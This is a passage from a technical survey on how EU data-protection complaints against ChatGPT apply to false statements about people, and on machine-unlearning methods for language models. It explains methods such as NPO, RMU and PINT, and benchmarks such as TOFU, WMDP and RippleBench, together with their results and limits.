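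noyb first tested these duties against ChatGPT in April 2024, with a complaint to the Austrian data-protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. The complainant was the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, as he confirmed to the author of Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI told him that it could not stop this. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Austria CSO files privacy complaint over ChatGPT misinformation*, the company called correction technically impossible and offered to filter or block the data on certain prompts instead. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) adds that OpenAI could not say where the data came from, and that it described factual accuracy in language models as "an area of active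 research".

The second case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb asks the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggests a fine.

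OpenAI told Euronews that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that predated online search. In the complaint, noyb accepts that search may make the false story less likely to reappear, but points out that the original conversation still exists. Deleting that conversation would be an ordinary database operation, unlike changing the model.

Search also may not help a person with little public presence, because there may be nothing accurate to find. Heise describes a court reporter whom ChatGPT falsely accused of crimes he had covered. A search for his name could return his articles about those crimes, and the model would again have to work out that he wrote about them and did not commit them.

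noyb's records show no published decision on either complaint. Both went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because OpenAI's European base is in Dublin and the GDPR normally puts one lead authority in charge of a cross-border case. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Schrems complaint reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025 and was still pending 19 months after filing. In the Norwegian case, noyb had argued that Norway could decide for itself because the Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real power over the model. But the DPC was the lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

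The DPC (2026) handled a Dutch complaint against OpenAI through an amicable settlement. The complainant had tried unsuccessfully to exercise their data rights. A settlement can help the person who complained, but it doesn't establish what the law requires in other cases.

In May 2024, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued the main regulatory guidance in a report on ChatGPT. It found that warning users about unreliable output was useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce also accepted that the purpose of the processing is to train the model, not to provide accurate information, according to William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*. Because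 users may still take the output as fact, OpenAI has to inform them properly about the output's limits and bears the burden of proving that its measures work.

The accuracy duty applies to a made-up statement only if the statement is personal data. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would probably count as personal data under that test, because it read like a news report and included true details about him.

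### Does blocking an output count as rectification?

Schrems's case provides the simplest argument against treating a block as rectification. He wanted ChatGPT to stop giving a wrong birth date, but the law also entitles him to have the date corrected, and a block supplies no date. A filter on his name could also hide true information about him. noyb objects more broadly that the duty to keep personal data accurate covers all processing, including inside the model, so it still applies to inaccurate data that users can no longer see. The person affected also can't check what remains in the model. noyb treats OpenAI's warnings about accuracy as an admission that its model cannot comply.

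OpenAI says it can't correct the item but can block it. A lawyer for OpenAI could add that Article 5 requires every reasonable step but no more, and allows erasure as an alternative to rectification. The argument is stronger in Holmen's case than in Schrems's, because Holmen needs the accusation withdrawn, and a reliable block would stop it from reaching readers. Jansen describes hallucinations as newly generated content, not copies of errors in the training data. If that is right, blocking the output may leave no stored accusation to erase.

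"Technically impossible" was too strong a claim even in 2024, at least for correcting a single answer. Researchers had been replacing individual facts in open models since 2022, with mixed results. OpenAI could also have stored Schrems's correct birth date in an external memory and supplied it whenever someone asked about him. This would have been closer to rectification than a block, because users would have received the right date without losing access to everything else about him. It would not have resolved noyb's objection about the data inside the model.

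The dispute is therefore about whether the duty of accuracy applies only to what the system tells people or also to what the weights can produce. A regulator that applied the duty to the weights as well could not rely on ChatGPT's current answers about Holmen, because web search may be masking the old ones. It would have to question the model in several wordings and languages, with search and filters switched off, to check whether the model still produced the accusation.

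## Removing knowledge by unlearning

Filters and external memories leave the old claim in the weights, so a developer who needs to remove it has to change the weights. Unlearning is an attempt to do this, usually by training the model a little further on a forget set and a retain set.

### The retrained model as a standard

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measures success against a retrained model, one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Using the retrained model itself would be ideal, but training a large model again for each request costs far too much. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) adds that the training data are often inaccessible. Without a retrained model, the comparison is also impossible.

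It can also be unclear which documents to leave out. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, which the developer can simply drop. But they ask what it would mean to forget a former US president, who appears in a great many documents. A widely reported fact raises the same problem. Suppose thousands of documents mention that Dana Reyes runs Norvik, many of them only in passing. If the developer drops only those that state it outright, the rest still contain strong hints. Dropping every document that names Reyes or Norvik would also remove the fact that Norvik makes tidal sensors. Each choice produces a different retrained model, and so a different standard for unlearning.

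A retrained model may also guess instead of saying it doesn't know. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives the example of an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. A model trained without data on this author answered that the father was a doctor and the mother a military officer. A wrong guess is acceptable for removal because it reveals nothing, but a newly invented claim could be as harmful as the old one to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who needed a false accusation withdrawn.

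### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda\, \nabla_\theta \big[-\log \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $\lambda$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

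Gradient ascent destroys the model if it continues, because the loss has no upper limit and the steps do not get smaller. A model gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its score has size $1-p$. This gradient fades in ordinary training as $p$ approaches 1, which lets training settle, but in gradient ascent it grows towards its maximum as $p$ approaches 0. Once the answer is unlikely, further steps achieve almost nothing on the forget set but keep changing weights that the model needs for everything else.

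Yao and colleagues tried to unlearn harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches the loss on those answers had passed 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies. By about 1,000 batches it produced nonsense in reply to both harmful and harmless prompts. For example, when asked which language everyone in Europe speaks, it repeated "Answer:".

A common remedy, called gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set. This helps but does not prevent the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget two invented authors, gradient ascent's results peaked at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, with or without a retain loss. The best stopping point varied from task to task with no clear pattern.

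### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, to slow down as the model forgets. It adapts a method that trains models to prefer one answer to another, but keeps only the rejected answer. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, which gives the answer probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

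$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Training lowers this loss, which can never fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each answer:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start the model and its copy are identical, so $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, $r$ and $W$ both approach 0. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls much more slowly and is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

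With negative preference optimization (NPO), the weights still drift from their starting values, but more slowly than with gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. A later variant, SimNPO, drops the frozen copy of the original model and uses the average log-probability per token instead.

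In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding a retain loss also improved forgetting, but giving it too much weight made forgetting worse again. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the normal form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model behaves roughly like a retrained one.

### Representation Misdirection

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's internal activity instead of directly lowering the probability of an answer. It chooses one layer and trains the model to reduce

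$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

$D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector that the chosen layer produces for text $x$, and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the corresponding vector from the frozen original model. $u$ is a random unit vector, fixed throughout training, $c$ sets how far to push along $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. The first term pushes the vectors for all forget text towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the vectors for retain text where they were.

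If the first term succeeds completely, later layers receive the same vector for every forget text and cannot distinguish between the texts. In the earlier example, the model could no longer distinguish between the author's father and mother. The push has to be strong enough, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) concludes that RMU works when $c$ is larger than the usual length of the forget text's vectors. The paper proposes setting $c$ automatically from that length.

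This collapse can remove neighbouring facts as well. Shkabrii and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 1B the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. RMU lowered accuracy on the same people's university subjects from 99% to 19%, even after the researchers tuned the layer and other settings.

Their own method, PINT, makes a weaker demand. The vectors for different forget texts may differ, as long as they carry no information about which token comes next. PINT measures this dependence as

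$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

where $m$ is the number of positions in the text, $K$ records how similar the vectors at each pair of positions are, and $L$ records whether the two positions have the same next token. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, and $\text{tr}$ adds up the diagonal. The result is high when positions with the same next token have similar vectors, so PINT lowers it on the forget set and uses a retain term like RMU's. The model then kept 97% accuracy on university subjects, while accuracy on occupations fell close to guessing, as it had with RMU.

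Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that HSIC limits how much forgotten text the model can reproduce. The share of forgotten tokens it predicts correctly, minus the share it would get by guessing, is at most $C\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$. The factor $C$ depends on the model and could grow during training, but in their experiments it never grew enough to cancel the benefit.

### Training on alternative answers

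A developer can also train the model to give a different answer. In the simplest version, the model trains on the forget-set questions with "I don't know" as the answer, together with ordinary retain data. Zhang and colleagues found that such models tend to give similar replies to common-sense questions too. A newer method, AltPO, penalises the original answer and rewards a plausible alternative. The resulting model behaves more like a retrained one, but when the facts concern a real person, the method deliberately teaches the model to make things up about them.

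### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, avoids most of the difficulty of retraining by using invented facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To produce the equivalent of the retrained model, they only need to fine-tune the same starting model on the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

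TOFU measures forgetting through the truth ratio, which compares how likely the model finds wrong and right answers to a question $q$:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the correct answer, $A$ is a set of five wrong answers in the same style, $P$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponents adjust for the number of tokens in each answer. If the correct answer is that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might name romance. A low ratio means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, after adjusting for length.

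Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value. Researchers usually treat a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then finds no significant difference between the two models. Excessive unlearning also leads to a poor score, since the model's truth ratios no longer resemble the reference model's.

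TOFU measures what the model retains with a single score called model utility. It applies three measures (the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the truth ratio) to three sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low result pulls the whole score down.

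None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tested in 2024 produced a useful model. When Llama 2 7B had to forget two invented authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01. On larger forget sets, the models that scored well on forgetting had become unusable. One model, asked about an author's future plans, began a sentence and then repeated the word "running". Where they measured the damage in detail, performance fell most on the invented authors the model was supposed to remember, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested later that year, only NPO with a retain loss passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on 20 authors while preserving most of the model's utility.

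Scores are now much higher. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues compared unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 3B using *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for running and testing them. The table gives forget quality for each number of forgotten authors and the range of model utility across the three tasks.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Model utility |
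|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.487–0.500 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.479–0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.484–0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.495–0.496 |

All four of these methods pass the 0.05 threshold on every task and leave the model usable. None of the methods in the original tests did both. RMU is clearly the weakest of the four by this measure. Gupta and colleagues also tested two methods that change only the prompt, and both scored 0.006 or lower on forget quality on the task with 20 authors.

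### WMDP: forgetting hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that models picked up in their original training. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current one has about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

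Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and used them to check the proxy. Models were about as accurate on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, at least for multiple-choice tests.

The forget set for biology consists of the research papers that the experts drew on, and the one for cybersecurity consists of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. Neither contains the questions. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage. No retrained model exists for comparison, so the target is 25%, the score from guessing. A separate exam, MMLU, measures general knowledge.

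Li and colleagues' original results came from an early version of RMU called CUT. It used the difference between the model's internal activity for the prompts "You are a novice at [topic]" and "You are an expert at [topic]", rather than a random direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Shkabrii and colleagues' 2026 result for a larger model below the original results.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
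|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | CUT, 2024 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B | None | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi 34B | CUT, 2024 | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | – | 53.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | PINT, 2026 | – | 27.6 | 75.0 |

An MMLU average can hide large losses in a few subjects. In Zephyr, CUT largely preserved scores in college biology and computer science but greatly reduced them in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets. Aiming for 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, may contribute to this damage. Someone who had never read the hazardous papers could still answer some of the questions from general biology, so a model retrained without those papers might score above 25%. Forcing a model down to 25% could therefore require it to lose legitimate knowledge.

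### Choosing which tokens to forget

Most tokens in a forget set carry no information that needs removing. In "his father was a florist", only "florist" reveals the fact, and penalising "was" or "a" mainly damages the model's English. Token-level methods therefore concentrate the penalty on the tokens that reveal the fact.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, identify which tokens to forget by whether forgetting them conflicts with the retain set. A model can stop predicting "florist" after an author's name without getting worse at other text, but stopping it from predicting "a" would make it worse. Their method, ATWU, needs no token labels. It adds a simple scorer that maps the model's internal vector at each token to a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the scorer and the model, with a limit on the total weight so that the scorer cannot select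 everything or nothing.

The choice of loss mattered as much as the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.2 1B, gradient ascent with the correct label for every token scored only 39.5 out of 100 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention. A loss that fades as an answer becomes unlikely scored 86.2 with the same labels and 41.5 without any token weighting. ATWU, which learned its own token weights, scored 78.1.

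They then compared ATWU with other methods for making Llama 3.1 8B forget 20 TOFU authors and Phi-3 Mini forget ten real public figures. Another language model judged answers to several rewordings of each question, and the worst case counted. The table shows, in per cent, how far the judge's score fell on the forget set, where a larger fall is better, and on the retain set, where a smaller fall is better. JensUn is a 2025 method that replaces the usual losses with a measure of the distance between probability distributions.

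| Method | TOFU, forget set | TOFU, retain set | Public figures, forget set | Public figures, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | – | – |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 85.4 | 36.1 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

JensUn removed the most knowledge but badly damaged the model's writing on TOFU, where its text won only 11% of comparisons with the original model's. ATWU had the best balance between removal and damage on both tasks. Removing knowledge of real people without harming other knowledge was much harder than doing so for invented authors, and even ATWU cut the model's score on the public figures' retain set by more than a fifth.

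These results nearly reverse the ranking in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, where NPO had almost perfect forget quality for 20 authors and RMU came last. The two teams used models of different sizes, and Yüce and colleagues found that RMU does much better with careful tuning than earlier work had reported. The measures also differ, since a model unlearned with NPO can closely match the reference model's truth ratios and still answer at least one rewording of a question correctly. Worst-case performance is a better test of removal, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

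To reduce the effect of tuning, Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings of seven methods on eight tests and compared each method's whole range of trade-offs between forgetting and utility. On a scale where 1 means reaching the target without any loss of utility, PINT averaged 0.95 and no other method exceeded 0.90. In one test, where Llama 2 7B had to forget BBC news articles, every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as one trained without them. Stopping the model from reciting the articles word for word was easier, and PINT did so while keeping 91% of the model's utility.

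### Frequently stated facts are harder to unlearn

TOFU is an easy case in one respect, because the training data contains only 20 short answers about each fictional author. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts that appear more often in training data are harder to remove. They trained four small models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, and included some biographies ten times as often as the rest. They then used questions and answers to make the models unlearn one attribute, such as a person's employer.

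In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on those questions to below 20% for both groups. The researchers also had the model continue a biography from its opening. On this test, accuracy stayed about 20 percentage points higher for the frequently repeated people than for the others. SimNPO showed the same pattern. The gap between the two formats widened in larger models, which seemed to have lost the facts when asked directly but could still complete the biography. Training on "I don't know" had little effect on the underlying facts, and the smallest model still completed at least 98% of biographies correctly.

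The researchers then tested real facts in OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data. For capitals, book authors and a broader set of questions, they counted how often the two names in each fact appeared close together in that data. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones, and the rare ones were again easier to unlearn. Famous facts also differ from obscure ones in other ways, but these differences are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the experiment with invented people assigned facts at random and varied only how often each was repeated.

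A high TOFU score is therefore weak evidence that a method could remove a fact that thousands of web pages repeat. If only a few pages name Reyes as Norvik's chief executive, the developer has a better chance of removing that fact than the same fact about a famous executive. A pathogen protocol may combine rare steps, which are easier to remove, with standard laboratory techniques that appear throughout the training data.

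### What a good score can establish

A high forget quality means that a statistical test found no clear difference between two models, which is weaker than showing that they are the same. The test is also easier to pass with less data. Forgetting two TOFU authors uses 40 questions, while forgetting 20 uses 400, so the test is more likely to miss the same difference in the smaller task.

A WMDP score near 25% means the model can no longer pick the right option. It may still be able to explain the same material in its own words, since recall can depend on the format of the question. A score well below 25% would be a warning sign, because a model has to recognise the right answer in some way to avoid it so consistently.

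Shkabrii and colleagues also tested unlearning without questions, using a model whose developers had added random noise to some of its training examples. The noise leaves a trace that a statistical test can detect. PINT made the trace undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with 63% for the best of the six other methods. Methods that score similarly on question-based benchmarks can differ widely in how well they erase the effect of particular training examples.

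Good scores on TOFU and WMDP are reasonable evidence that a model no longer gives the answers in ordinary use, which may be enough for a withdrawal, but they do not show that the knowledge has been removed. A model may still be able to deduce a forgotten fact from others it has kept. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, adversarial prompts recovered information in 73% to 84% of attempts from models treated with the same methods that had scored well on forget quality.

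## What unlearning leaves deducible and what it takes away

After unlearning, a model may still hold facts from which someone can deduce the removed one. The same unlearning run can also remove facts the model was meant to keep. Attempts to fix one of these failures often make the other worse.

### Deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of deduction with a family tree. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can deduce the forgotten fact from these two.

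A fact is deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what remains. Let $K$ be the facts the model holds before unlearning, $U$ the facts it loses, and $R$ a set of rules such as "the child of a woman's husband is her child". If $\Omega$ stands for everything that follows from a set of facts under the rules, then the target fact $k$ is deeply unlearned when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

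This is belief contraction applied to the facts in a model. The unlearning is minimal if restoring any one of the lost facts would make the target deducible again. In the example, the model must lose the target and either the fact about Camila's husband or the one about Wyatt's father. Losing all three also achieves deep unlearning, but it isn't minimal.

Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set $U^*$ gives the highest figure. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that it has kept:

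$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Suppose the model also knows Camila's job and Wyatt's birthplace, which makes five facts. A method that removes only the target has 50% recall and 100% accuracy. One that removes the target and both supporting facts has 100% recall, but its accuracy is 67%, because it removed one of the three facts it could have kept. Any recall below 100% leaves at least one way to deduce the target, so a recall of 50% doesn't mean that the target is half as easy to deduce.

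The researchers fine-tuned four models on EDU-RELAT, their dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They tried to make each model forget 55 family facts, one at a time, and used 48 rules to check what it could still deduce. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little other damage, but no method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. The table gives average results in per cent for the two larger models. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

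| Method | Accuracy at 80% recall or more, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy at 80% recall or more, Llama 3 8B | Recall at 80% accuracy or more, Llama 2 7B | Recall at 80% accuracy or more, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 77 | 72 | 75 | 73 |
| NPO | 69 | 74 | 70 | 44 |
| Task vector | 64 | 63 | 58 | 48 |

These losses are large for the removal of one fact, and 80% recall is a lenient target. Deep unlearning is difficult partly because removing a single family fact can require removing more than ten others. The damage fell mainly on facts of the same type. At 80% recall, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of biographical facts in the two Llama models but only about 60% of family relationships.

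Real leaks can also be harder to prevent than these rules suggest. The rule about husbands and children fails for stepchildren, but an attacker's good guess may do as much harm as a proof. Newer benchmarks test a wider range of inferences. *GONE* (2026) builds chains of two and three facts from knowledge graphs, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds other reasoning structures and deliberate attempts to recover the removed facts.

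### Finding the routes and cutting them

EDU-RELAT comes with a complete list of facts and rules, which a developer working on an ordinary model doesn't have. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues introduced DUMIC in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. This method searches the model itself for the facts that support a target fact (for example, the target that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings).

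1. **Search.** The method asks the model for facts about Ron, then for facts about each person or thing in the answers, until it reaches Ginny or a length limit. It also uses the Jacobian lens, the tool described earlier for translating internal activity into words, to find names that the model's answers leave out.
2. **Select.** Another language model checks whether the facts along each route really support the target. DUMIC then discards facts that the original model can't answer confidently in a multiple-choice question.
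3. **Sever.** The method chooses the cheapest set of facts that includes at least one from every route. The cost of removing a fact $t$ is the model's confidence in it, $u(t)$:

$$C^* = \arg\min_C \sum_{t \in C} u(t) \quad \text{such that } C \text{ contains a fact from every route}$$

An ordinary unlearning method then removes the target and the facts in $C^*$. Suppose the model knows that Arthur is the father of both Ron and Ginny, and that Molly is their mother. The target can then be deduced in two ways, each using two facts. If the model is less confident about Ginny's parents than about Ron's, DUMIC removes the two facts about Ginny and keeps the two about Ron. Confidence is only a rough guide to what users would miss, since a model can be very confident about something trivial.

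Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with 100 target facts from the seven novels, chosen because they had the most supporting routes. A route counts as broken if the unlearned model gets any fact on it wrong, and it earns partial credit if the model only becomes less confident. The table shows the average route score, where 1 means every route is broken, and the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

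| Unlearning method | What it removes | Routes, Qwen | Neighbours, Qwen | Routes, Gemma | Neighbours, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| NPO with retain loss | Targets and DUMIC's cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| NPO with retain loss | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| SimNPO | Targets only | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
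| SimNPO | Targets and DUMIC's cut | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| SimNPO | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

As the table shows, cutting more routes means losing more of the true and usually harmless facts that make them up. Removing each extra fact can also damage its own neighbours. In Qwen, DUMIC added 136 supporting facts to the 100 targets for removal, while removing every supporting fact the search found would have added 516. The most extreme result came from gradient ascent on Gemma, where removing every supporting fact broke all the routes but also reduced the scores for neighbouring facts and step-by-step reasoning to zero.

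Some of DUMIC's gain comes from training on more examples. Expanding the targets-only forget set for Qwen to the size of DUMIC's also raised the routes score, by between a third and three-quarters of the original gain, depending on the unlearning method. Choosing the supporting facts still helped with all five methods, but it always removed some neighbouring knowledge.

The method also works less well on longer lists of targets. The average routes score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Even a high average may leave a target exposed, because an attacker needs only one open route. The search can also miss routes. It found at least one for 96% of the targets in Qwen and 93% in Gemma, but it found fewer routes overall than the researchers' own graph of the novels contained.

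### How damage changes with distance

A developer who checks only the forget set and a general exam can't see how unlearning affects the subjects in between. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measure this in *RippleBench* by arranging questions according to their distance from the unlearned topic. They had a language model name the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning and generated five multiple-choice questions per article, which gave 352,961 different questions in total.

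Distance is either an article's position in the list of search results or the similarity between the numerical representations of two articles. For influenza B virus, the first ten results include other influenza viruses. Rhinoviruses appear between positions 50 and 100 and herd immunity between 250 and 500, and after 500 the results include lists of films. If $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average loss of accuracy on topics at that distance:

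$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c, c') = x}\big[\text{Acc}(\theta, c') - \text{Acc}(\theta', c')\big]$$

"Ripple effect" here means only collateral damage.

Rinberg and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All of them lowered accuracy most near the unlearned topics and had some effect on distant ones. Under ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later retraining, caused large losses at every distance. The other five methods were RMU, RMU with adversarial training, and three that suppress or redirect internal activity. Under most of these five, accuracy also recovered with distance, at different rates.

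The loss of accuracy also depends on when training stops. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily as training continued, while with ELM it fell a lot early on and then partly recovered. A developer who picks a checkpoint only by how much it has forgotten could therefore choose one that has lost more accuracy than necessary.

ELM's curve looked almost the same on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, and RMU's was similar on Zephyr. The researchers conclude that the pattern depends more on the method than on the model. But all three models were trained conventionally, so differences in how a model organises its knowledge may still matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models with different amounts of shared structure between the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept. For the same amount of forgetting with RMU, the model with the least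 shared structure lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge it was meant to keep as the model with the most.

Most methods sharply lowered accuracy on the original WMDP questions but, surprisingly, had much less effect on RippleBench questions about the same or closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings without changing the underlying concept.

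The gap between WMDP and RippleBench scores has other possible explanations. WMDP asks about specialist knowledge close to real hazards, while RippleBench draws its questions from encyclopedia articles. A method that worked as intended, removing the specialist knowledge and keeping the general facts, would show the same gap. The usual WMDP forget set also leaves out the test questions, so the methods can't just have learned to fail those questions. In addition, about 82% of RippleBench's correct answers are B or C, and a damaged model that always chose C would score 44%. The gap is a good reason to test several versions of each question, but it doesn't prove that the hazardous knowledge survived.

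### Too little and too much at once

Unlearning a fact, like editing one, also affects whatever the model represents in a similar way, which only partly matches what someone could deduce. As a result, in the tests on family trees, gradient ascent erased about 40% of the family relationships at a level of recall that can still leave a way to deduce the target.

The same could happen if a developer tried to remove Dana Reyes's position at Norvik. The model might also lose the fact that Norvik makes tidal sensors, since both facts concern the same company, yet retain the facts that Reyes founded Norvik and that its founder runs it, especially if those facts came from differently worded texts. Stronger unlearning would eventually remove them too, but probably only after doing more damage to other facts about Norvik. Adjusting the strength alone can't correct both errors, so the developer has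 to specify which facts to remove.

### Gaps that standard tests miss

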